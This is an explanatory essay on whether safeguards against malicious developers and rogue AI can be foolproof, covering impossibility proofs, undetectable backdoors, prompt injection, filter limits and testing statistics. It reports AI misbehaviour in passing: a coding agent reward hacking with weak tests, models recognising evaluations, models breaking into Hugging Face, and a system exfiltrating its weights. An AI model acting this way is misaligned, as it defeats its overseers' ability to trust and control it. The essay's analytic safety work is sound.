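# Malicious developers and rogue AI systems: can safeguards be made foolproof at the present pace of development?

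## Two sources of harm, and what a foolproof safeguard would be

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do serious harm if a person builds or uses it for that purpose, or if it acts against its designers' intentions. Developers and governments try to prevent both with safeguards. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are applied around the model, such as monitoring, or in wider society, such as repairing vulnerable software faster. Whether such safeguards could ever be foolproof has become a more pressing question as AI systems grow more capable and more of them work as agents. Agents take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, instead of only answering questions.

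The public usually asks this question about rogue robots, and "robot" here nearly always means any AI system, with or without a body. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, thought the fictional scenario in which robots become self-aware and rebel was probably the least likely route to a dangerous machine. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), pointed out that a system without a body could do great damage by manipulating people.

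### Misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the AI laboratory Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. It sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker wants help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The other two categories have no adversary. A mistake happens when the system does not know that its action will do harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing any single one of them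 would not have prevented the harm.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad technical sense. A system "knows" the reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or its training, so that researchers could in principle predict it from the model's internal activity. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words. If it tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the system had no information about where the user was. But if a coding agent is rewarded for every change that goes into use, and learns to write weak tests and take shortcuts where reviewers seldom look, the agent is misaligned even without malice, because the reason for the bad code is inside the system.

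The coding agent is also an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to reward. A related difficulty is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it is being tested. This can change how it behaves. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that experts from more than 30 countries advised on.

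Misalignment in this sense is a broad category that includes habitually flattering users. "Rogue system" is a narrower term for an AI system that knowingly acts outside what its designers or operators authorised, with no person directing it to. People still disagree about when the word "rogue" applies. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom discusses a press article that rejected the word for the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026.

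Misuse and misalignment are worth separating because they need different defences. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from the wrong people. Against misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose to train the model well and, in case the training fails, to treat it like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring. These aims can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people ask will also do it for people who ask for harm. They think methods without this side effect are possible in principle, so the conflict may not be permanent.

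### Three kinds of malicious developer

Both of DeepMind's definitions require the harm to go against the developer's intent, so on a literal reading, harm that the developer wants is neither misuse nor misalignment. A wider definition of misuse, as harm that anyone intends and uses an AI system to cause, covers this case. A malicious developer is then someone who trains, modifies or builds on an AI system to cause harm or to hide a purpose in it. Malicious developers differ mainly in how much of the system they control.

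- **Training a system with a harmful or hidden purpose.** This developer controls the data, the objective and most of what outsiders learn about either. He or she can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. The culprit may also be an insider at an honest company; Yampolskiy's list of people with enough access to sabotage a project runs from programmers to the janitor.
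- **Altering an open-weight model.** Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters ("weights") of such a model. According to Shah and colleagues, a little further training is often enough to remove its safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall the model after its release.
- **Building a harmful product on a hosted model.** Here the provider keeps the parameters on its own computers, can watch the requests and can close the account. This developer controls the least.

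Yampolskiy considered deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every flaw that an honest one might produce by accident. This follows only if malicious developers have about as much skill and money as honest ones. That is doubtful for training a model from scratch, at least for private groups, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Altering somebody else's model is far cheaper. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) predicted that open code would let people with little technical skill convert a safe product into a harmful one, but it offered no solution. It also considered closed code worse in another respect, because a malicious group could work on it unobserved.

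A reckless developer does not intend harm. Pistono and Yampolskiy describe how ill-informed designers might connect an untested system to the internet, give it goals whose side effects nobody has examined, or put it in charge of power plants or financial markets. The damage could equal anything a malicious developer achieves, but the remedy is different, because a reckless developer will probably adopt a safeguard if it is cheap or required by law, while a malicious one will remove it.

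### Two cases that do not sort neatly

Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its parameters out of the laboratory. Two more ordinary combinations are also worth examining.

Suppose a person deliberately releases an autonomous agent with a harmful goal. Bengio treats this as the simplest route to catastrophe, because one or a few people are enough once the recipe for a dangerous system is generally accessible. The release is misuse, but the agent then works without further instruction, and if it takes steps the person never authorised, it is also a rogue system. The person may be unwilling or unable to stop it, so an off-switch that only they control cannot be relied on. Refusal training helps little if they have a private copy of the model that they can alter. Protection has to come either before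 the release, from limits on who obtains the model, or afterwards, from the defences of the people and organisations under attack.

An outsider can also cause harm through an honest user's agent by planting text in web pages or e-mail that the agent takes for instructions. The developer and user mean well, and the system has no harmful purpose of its own. This is still misuse on the wider definition, because someone other than the user intends the harm. In 2015 Yampolskiy described the general case, in which a system is safe on release but someone later hacks it or feeds it false information. Vetting users would not help here, but both the user and the developer will gladly cooperate with limits on what the agent may do.

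| Case | Adversary | Parties to trust | Safeguards that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use of a hosted model, or a harmful product built on it | User or product builder | Provider | Refusal training, monitoring, access limits, closing accounts |
| Altered open-weight model | Whoever altered it | Original developer, up to the release | Testing before release; defences in society |
| System trained with a hidden purpose | Its developer, or an insider | Independent evaluators, users | Outside testing, checks on the model's origin, limited permissions |
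| Misaligned system | The system | Developer and user | Better training, monitoring, limited permissions |
| Agent released on purpose to do harm | The releaser, perhaps also the agent | Potential victims, authorities | Control of access before release; hardened targets |
| Honest user's agent under an outsider's control | The outsider | Developer and user | Limited permissions, confirmation of risky steps, screening of what the agent reads |

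No safeguard appears in every row. A measure could work perfectly against one adversary and be useless against another because the second can turn it off.

### Foolproof, or below a stated level of risk

A foolproof safeguard would never fail, whatever the input, the user or the system's own behaviour. Because this must hold in every case, one failure is enough to show that a safeguard is not foolproof, while a long run of successes does not prove that it is.

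Safety engineers normally aim to reduce risk to an acceptable level rather than eliminate it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) follows international standards in defining risk mitigation this way. The risk that remains after safeguards are in place is called residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) accepts that developers cannot design out every risk, so a "risk owner" must either accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In its example, a developer trains a model on human ratings so that it refuses harmful requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. The rating-based training has also made the model more inclined to flatter, and the risk owner may choose to accept that. A safety case records this kind of reasoning in a structured argument, backed by evidence,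 that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

"Safe enough" means little until someone states how much risk is acceptable. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most advanced models, but that clear methods for defining acceptable risk were lacking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one such framework a score of 10% for proof that its measures were sufficient. The framework asserts that if one layer of safeguards fails, the others remain effective, but it gives no specific reason to believe that the layers together meet the developer's own threshold.

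Layering several safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours it over relying on a single technique, because no known technique is dependable enough when the stakes are catastrophic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to calculate the combined protection. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *mᵢ*, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through all of them with probability *m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ*. Three such layers that each miss one attack in a hundred would together miss one in a million.

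Multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all three share. Then the layers fail together about once in a thousand attacks, a thousand times as often as the product of their miss rates, and adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely lowers that rate. An intelligent adversary will look for that weakness. To avoid shared blind spots, Shah and colleagues want the people who attack a safeguard in testing to be separate from the people who built it.

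### The lag argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) had seen checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he concluded that human understanding of machines must develop in step with their performance, or criticism will come too late to matter. One of his examples is a bottle factory with instructions to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

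Wiener was thinking of well-meaning designers. Pistono and Yampolskiy complained in 2016 that hundreds of papers proposed ways to build a safe machine and none, to their knowledge, examined how someone might build a malevolent one. Bengio brought the two concerns together in a 2023 essay. A rogue system could come from a person who wants destruction, or from companies and armies that give their systems more autonomy to beat a rival. Even if researchers learned to build safe systems, he saw no clear way to stop others from building unsafe ones.

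From these worries one can assemble an argument with five premises, each of which answers to a different kind of evidence.

1. **Growth in capability raises the possible harm.** The evidence is capability tests and studies of uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Defenders gain from AI too, and in cyberattacks it remains uncertain which side gains more.
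2. **A safeguard can be fully tested only once the capability exists.** Controlled experiments bear on this, as do studies of how suddenly capabilities appear. Shah and colleagues concede that developers must prepare before they have clear evidence of the dangerous capability. Their answer is that progress is roughly continuous, so that tests on today's model say something about the next. In the research literature they found only a few dramatic jumps on single tasks, and their two examples both followed a roughly tenfold or larger increase in training computation. But the continuity they rely on is relative to computation and research effort. They expressly assume no limit on how fast progress may go by the calendar.
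3. **Testing and repair take time.** Dated records would show this: when a capability appeared, when someone found the flaw, when a fix was in place. AI systems may take over part of the safety work and shorten the interval, as Shah and colleagues hope.
4. **Competition shortens the time available.** The relevant evidence is conduct, such as release dates, the length of testing and decisions to delay. Bengio and colleagues state that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, and Shah and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom". Both are plausible judgements, and neither is a measurement.
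5. **Some failures cannot be undone.** Incident histories and the facts of each technology decide this one. It is certainly true of open-weight releases. Many other failures are reversible, since a provider can correct or withdraw a hosted model.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, each new dangerous capability brings a safeguard lag, the time between its appearance and the arrival of an adequate safeguard. If premise 5 also holds, that lag is dangerous even if the eventual safeguard is excellent. How much of the time society is exposed depends on the pace of development. If a new dangerous capability appears every twelve months and each safeguard takes six, society is exposed half the time. If capabilities appear every four months and safeguards still take six, there is always at least one capability without an adequate safeguard.

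Those figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) express the problem as a gap, *G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)*, where *C_AI* is what AI systems can do that matters and *C_control* is society's capacity to understand, restrict and interrupt it. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They also point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have started with a margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

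## What mathematics says about guaranteed safety

Only a proof could establish that a safeguard is foolproof, because a proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody has tried. Safety research needs such proofs more than other AI research does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that most of the field tries to show what a system can do on average, while safety researchers have to show that nobody can make it do certain things. If a system scores 99.9% on a safety test, the 0.1% of cases it failed therefore matter more than the score.

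Mathematicians have also proved that some guarantees are impossible under certain conditions. People sometimes cite these results as proof that AI can never be safe, and much of the disagreement is about whether real systems meet those conditions.

### Why no program can detect all harm

The best-known impossibility result comes from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this result to the question of whether a program will harm people. The press took up the argument after the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2021.

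1. Suppose that someone has a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if it reaches its second stage, and it reaches the second stage only if *T* finishes.
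4. Give the new program to the harm-checker. If the answer is "harmful", *T* finishes. If the answer is "harmless", *T* runs forever.
5. The harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Since nothing can do that, no perfect harm-checker exists.

Rice's theorem extends this result from harm to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more intuitive version. Suppose a verifier could correctly approve or reject any AI model. Someone could then build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it. The verifier would be wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

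Alfonseca and colleagues require a containment control to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and to let it run otherwise. Their theorem depends on the second requirement. It does not rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker would never let a harmful program through, but it must also block some harmless ones. The theorem does not establish how many, or how useful the permitted programs would be. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, likewise concluded that the argument does not prevent practical work on safety.

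### Systems built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs, which designers do not have to build. They can start from components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. An unlimited number of systems can be built this way. A later version of the paper appeared in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

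An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes. If its input has *L* bits, someone could in principle check it by running it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs, and the halting problem would not prevent this. In practice, there are too many inputs to test. A message of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 2³²⁰ possible values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

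Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to control the output instead of verifying the network. They place a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output, between the network and the world. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a default that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, however badly the network behaves. For a motor that must never exceed a certain speed, the judge is a single comparison and the guarantee is useful. But nobody knows how to write a judge for "do not harm people", which Melo and colleagues name as the main practical difficulty.

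Agents create another problem because they run a model in a loop. Nothing ensures that the loop ends, and a judge that approves each output separately does not assess the combined effect of the actions. The proposed remedy is a hard limit on the number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to determine whether the agent is aligned, but the authors stress that the answer may still be no, so the word "resolve" in the later title overstates the result.

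Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that designers should write only checkable programs. They agree that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its requirements, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They do not think it can help with a superintelligent machine, which would take the state of the world as its input and would have to be able to run any program to work on problems like epidemics and climate change. This is an unproven prediction about what useful systems will need. A system can also be very general in what it computes while a simple check limits its actions, such as which accounts it can pay or which valves it can open.

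How much usefulness designers would have to sacrifice for checkability is therefore an open question.

### How hard it is to check a real network

Even where a check is possible in principle, it may take too long to be useful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews what theorists have proved about this. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm that a given input makes the network violate a property, but nobody knows a method that finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

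The difficulty comes from the network's units. In the networks that Katz and colleagues studied, a unit called a ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If someone fixes which units pass numbers on and which return zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But each unit has two possible states, so *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Algorithms can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case each extra unit may double the work, and doubling the computing power then makes it possible to check only one more unit. Faster computers alone will therefore not allow exact verification to keep pace with growing networks.

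According to Großmann, Agarwal (2026) applied similar reasoning to alignment. For networks in which information flows only forwards, deciding whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. For architectures that can run any program, the problem is undecidable. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify such a property when there is no limit on the possible inputs, because the system might behave differently on the next one.

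All of these are worst-case results. They imply that no method will quickly and correctly check every network, so a regulator could not simply require developers to run a universal safety-verification program. A particular network may still be easy to check, and designers can choose networks that are easy to analyse or settle for a proof about a small but important component. Großmann makes the same concession about restricted systems. An unverified system is one that nobody has proved safe or unsafe, so it may still be safe.

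Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where the hard part is confirming that no violation exists. He concludes, partly from this, that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense. But he also mentions that Reluplex, an algorithm from Katz and colleagues, has shown promise in verifying specific, bounded problems. His other main argument is that machine learning would need examples of safe behaviour in every context, which nobody can list. However, learning from examples is useful because models generalise beyond them. They do so imperfectly, which is a good reason to doubt that training alone can be foolproof, but it doesn't make foolproof training logically impossible.

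### Filters outside the model

Developers who cannot verify a model can still screen its prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on this screening, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist (puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation). Under that assumption, there are language models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

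This shows that such models exist. The paper grants that the one it constructs may be contrived, but replies that weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have repeatedly led to real attacks. Its example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that people considered a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on an external filter that uses little computing power as the only safeguard. It does not estimate how often filters on existing models fail, which only testing can show. It also does not rule out monitors that examine the model's internal activity.

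Ball and colleagues object to relying on a more powerful filter because, if the filter is as capable as the model, someone then has to make sure that the filter is aligned.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious developer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the parameters and training data.

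The user still has some defence. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their method to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there were none. They borrow a technique developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. The user asks the model about randomly chosen inputs, rather than the input of interest, and works out the desired answer from the replies.

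As a small example with invented numbers, suppose the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, with arithmetic that wraps around so that 99 + 1 = 0. The true function is linear, meaning that the correct answer is always a fixed multiple of the input, here 3*x*. A supplier delivers a model *f* that is correct on 95 inputs and gives answers the supplier chose on the other five. The user knows the true function is linear but doesn't know the multiplier or which inputs are corrupt.

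Suppose that 20 is one of the corrupt inputs. The correct answer is 60, but the model returns 7, and it will do so every time anyone asks. The user instead picks a random number *r* and computes

*f(20 + r) − f(r)*.

If *r* is 50, the model's answer for 70 is 210, which wraps around to 10, and its answer for 50 is 150, which wraps around to 50. The difference is 10 − 50 = −40, which wraps around to 60. This is the correct answer for 20, and the user got it without asking the model about 20. The method works whenever neither *r* nor *x* + *r* is a corrupt input, because 3(*x* + *r*) − 3*r* = 3*x*.

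The supplier chose the corrupt inputs in advance, but cannot predict *r*. Since *r* is equally likely to be any of the hundred numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around, *x* + *r* is also equally likely to be any of them, whatever *x* is. Each of the two questions therefore has a 5% chance of hitting a corrupt input, so the chance that at least one does is at most 10%.

The user now repeats the calculation with 15 fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 votes are wrong. With a 10% error rate per vote, the probability of that is

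Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 8 to 15, ≈ 0.000034,

or about 3 in 100,000. More votes would lower it further. The approach works as long as the corrupt inputs make up less than a quarter of the total, because each vote is then more likely to be right than wrong.

Older defences query the model at points close to the input and combine the answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer can corrupt all of those nearby points without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Random queries across the entire input range mostly avoid the corrupt inputs. The user does not have to trust the supplier and only needs to confirm, with a modest random sample, that the model is accurate on average.

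Real inputs are usually ordinary numbers within a limited range and don't wrap around, so *x* + *r* may fall outside the range, or in a part of it that the attacker has corrupted. The paper solves this by drawing two random points on a straight line with *x*, so that each point taken alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The user extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points to estimate the output at *x*, repeats the procedure and takes the median. This needs no new training data, whereas fitting a new linear model would need more data as the number of variables grew.

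The disadvantage is that small inaccuracies in the model grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables, *n*. For curves described by polynomials of degree *d*, the growth can be on the order of (*nd*²)ᵈ, which is 729,000 for ten variables and degree three. The paper also gives a method for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

This does not yet extend to language models, and size is not the only reason. For *r* to cancel out, the correct answers must follow, at least approximately, a rule of a certain kind, and the defender must know this beforehand. Nobody knows a rule that would give the right reply to one prompt from the replies to random other prompts. Random strings of text also differ greatly from the prompts on which people have measured a model's accuracy, and majority voting is difficult when two good answers may not share a sentence. Goldwasser, Shafer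 and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and consider finding broader families of suitable functions a central open problem. Until someone finds a family that covers language, defenders of language models have to rely on methods whose success they can measure only by experiment.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, and funded research programmes are now working on such guarantees. The approach has three parts, according to Großmann. A world model is a mathematical account of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

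For an AI system that controls a chemical reactor, the world model would contain equations for how temperature and pressure respond to the valves, and the specification might be that the temperature stays below a certain limit. The verifier might prove that the chance of exceeding that limit is less than one in a million per year. Unlike a test, the proof would cover situations nobody had tried.

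Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on the world model and the specification. If a valve sticks in a way that the equations do not allow for, the proof no longer applies to the actual reactor. If the specification mentions temperature but not toxic emissions, the system can satisfy it and still poison the neighbours. The effect on the overall risk is easy to put in a formula:

*P(harm) ≤ P(violation, if model and specification are adequate) + P(model or specification is inadequate)*.

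Suppose the verifier has proved that the first term is at most one in a million, and the engineers estimate the second at 1%. The total can then be as high as about 1%, and improving the proof will barely lower that figure. The second term is estimated from expert judgement or experience rather than proved.

The second term may be small for a reactor, because engineers know the physics well, but it is much larger for a system that deals with the whole of society. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but later a pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and the same ability becomes dangerous. No world model could have included this danger when the work was done, because the pathogen had not yet emerged.

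Early certificates for systems built on language models depend heavily on such conditions. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents one for the sensitivity of "embeddings", the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of a text. The certificate is mathematically sound, but in a test on a public question-answering dataset, its central condition held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. An adversary who can choose the length of the query can therefore usually avoid the guarantee.

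Developers also cannot assume that two separate guarantees combine into a broader one. *CAGE* (2026) proves this for agents that act on information from other software. For example, suppose an agent may pay bills of up to €100 from a business account and up to €80 from a private one. The software reports that a bill is for €75 and that the account is a business account. One certificate covers errors of up to €10 in the amount, and it passes because €85 is below the €100 limit. Another covers an error in the account type, and it passes because €75 is below the €80 limit. If both reports are wrong, the agent can pay €85 from a private account, which is over the limit. A proof has to cover the two errors together, and the number of combinations rises quickly as a system gets more parts.

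Guarantees of this kind could still help against some malicious developers. An independent expert can check a proof without trusting whoever supplied it, which is not true of a developer's own test results. This only helps when the supplier has to satisfy a customer or a regulator, so it would not stop someone from running an altered model in private.

### Is alignment "neither solvable nor sufficient"?

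Großmann uses many of these results in a broader argument that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee it where it does have one, and that achieving it would not make society safe.

Großmann notes that people's values, the target of alignment, conflict and change, and that AI systems may themselves change them. Judging a system by its results is no more reliable. If an AI system had invented today's dominant model architecture in 2000, most people would have called that aligned behaviour, but later harm could make the same act look misaligned. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a system to embody human values in general. It matters less for preventing catastrophes, since people who disagree about most things can still agree that an AI system should not help to build a biological weapon. He answers that nobody can identify all catastrophic risks in advance.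 That is true, but a specification that omits some risks is still useful.

Großmann uses "not solvable" in a more limited sense than the title suggests. He accepts that narrow alignment problems may have solutions under restricted conditions, and that the complexity theorems concern the worst case. The theorems support the claim that no general method will certify a complex system for every situation it may meet in open-ended use, but not the stronger claim that nobody can make a system safe enough for a particular purpose.

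His case against "safe enough" is about scale. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it a hundred million times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad each failure is and whether another safeguard catches it. Ten wrong refusals a day hardly matter. But if an agent can copy itself to other computers, a single failure may spread, so a low failure rate per use is poor protection.

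Großmann has better support for the claim that alignment is not sufficient. One reason is misuse, for which he cites a game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues (2026). If an AI system cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the first group also helps the second. Acts that are each permissible can also cause harm in combination. For example, public bodies that invite comments have always relied on the effort it takes to write hundreds of them, and AI removes that effort.

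The evidence that aligned agents become misaligned as a group is weaker. Shen and colleagues (2026) found that organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that neither this study nor the others he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments therefore show that current safety training does not reliably carry over from one agent to many, but they cannot establish what would happen with agents whose alignment was certain.

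Großmann still regards alignment as an important form of risk control, but he objects to treating it as a problem that researchers will one day solve for good. He wants governments and companies to invest now in monitoring AI's effects after release and in making institutions more resilient.

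## What testing can establish about rare failures

Nobody can yet prove that a language model is safe, so developers have to rely on tests. No finite set of tests can cover every input, so a thousand refusals do not establish that a model always refuses. Researchers also cannot keep testing until something breaks, as engineers might with a steel beam. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that this would be unethical if the failure could be a catastrophe.

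Testing can still put an upper limit on how often a system fails. When a test finds no failures, statisticians can calculate that limit with a simple formula called the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any *p* so high that a clean run of this length would have been very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

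(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean tests, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot establish that. Lower limits require many more tests:

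| Failures allowed at ten million uses a day | Failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a day | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 a day | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 a year | 1 in 3.65 billion | about 11 billion |

If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630. The developer will probably repair the flaw and test again. Strictly, the repaired model is a new system, and the earlier tests count towards it only if the repair changed nothing else. The same is true of each new release, so frequent releases leave less time to collect evidence about any one model. OpenAI was preparing a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the cycle had become too fast (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, 2026).

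The formula's accuracy also depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 100 requests, each worded in 30 ways, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike. The testers then have only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the people or programs that grade the answers notice only 80% of failures, the limit rises by a quarter. If a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will not help.

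Above all, the test cases have to resemble real use. That is hard when some users are trying to get past the safeguards, because they will not choose their prompts at random. *Epistemic Norms* therefore recommends that researchers treat a safety claim as a conjecture and try hard to refute it. Skilled attackers find failures much faster than random sampling does. But if they find none, the test establishes only that people with those skills did not succeed in that amount of time, not how often the system fails.

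### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers in other fields met this problem decades ago. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous testing. A thousand copies running at once would still need 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical testing could not feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software at that level. Models that extrapolate from how quickly programmers find and fix faults did not remove the need for enormous amounts of testing.

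Self-driving cars have a less demanding target, but road tests would still take years to show that they meet it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), at the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their standard. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence besides test driving.

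Language models are easier than aircraft to test at scale because a developer can run many copies at once. Thirty million short automated tests are expensive but possible, whereas three billion hours of test flights are not. Tests of agents that work for hours cost far more, and someone has to check each long series of actions for failures. For short exchanges, at least, it is harder to make the tests resemble what users and attackers will do than to run enough of them.

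*Epistemic Norms* uses the aviation figure only as an analogy, because AI safety lacks the records of past failure rates, the settled list of ways to fail, and the stable conditions that make such a number meaningful. It suggests instead that developers should have stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe or permanent. This is sensible, but it does not tell a developer how much evidence is enough.

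### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails can usually make another attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' own reports on prompt injection, which the update describes as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, and covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate fell over that period but remained high. In one crowd-sourced study, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks.

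If the attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would mean a 6.7% chance on each attempt. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A safeguard that blocks 93% of attempts would therefore fail against almost anyone willing to try a hundred times.

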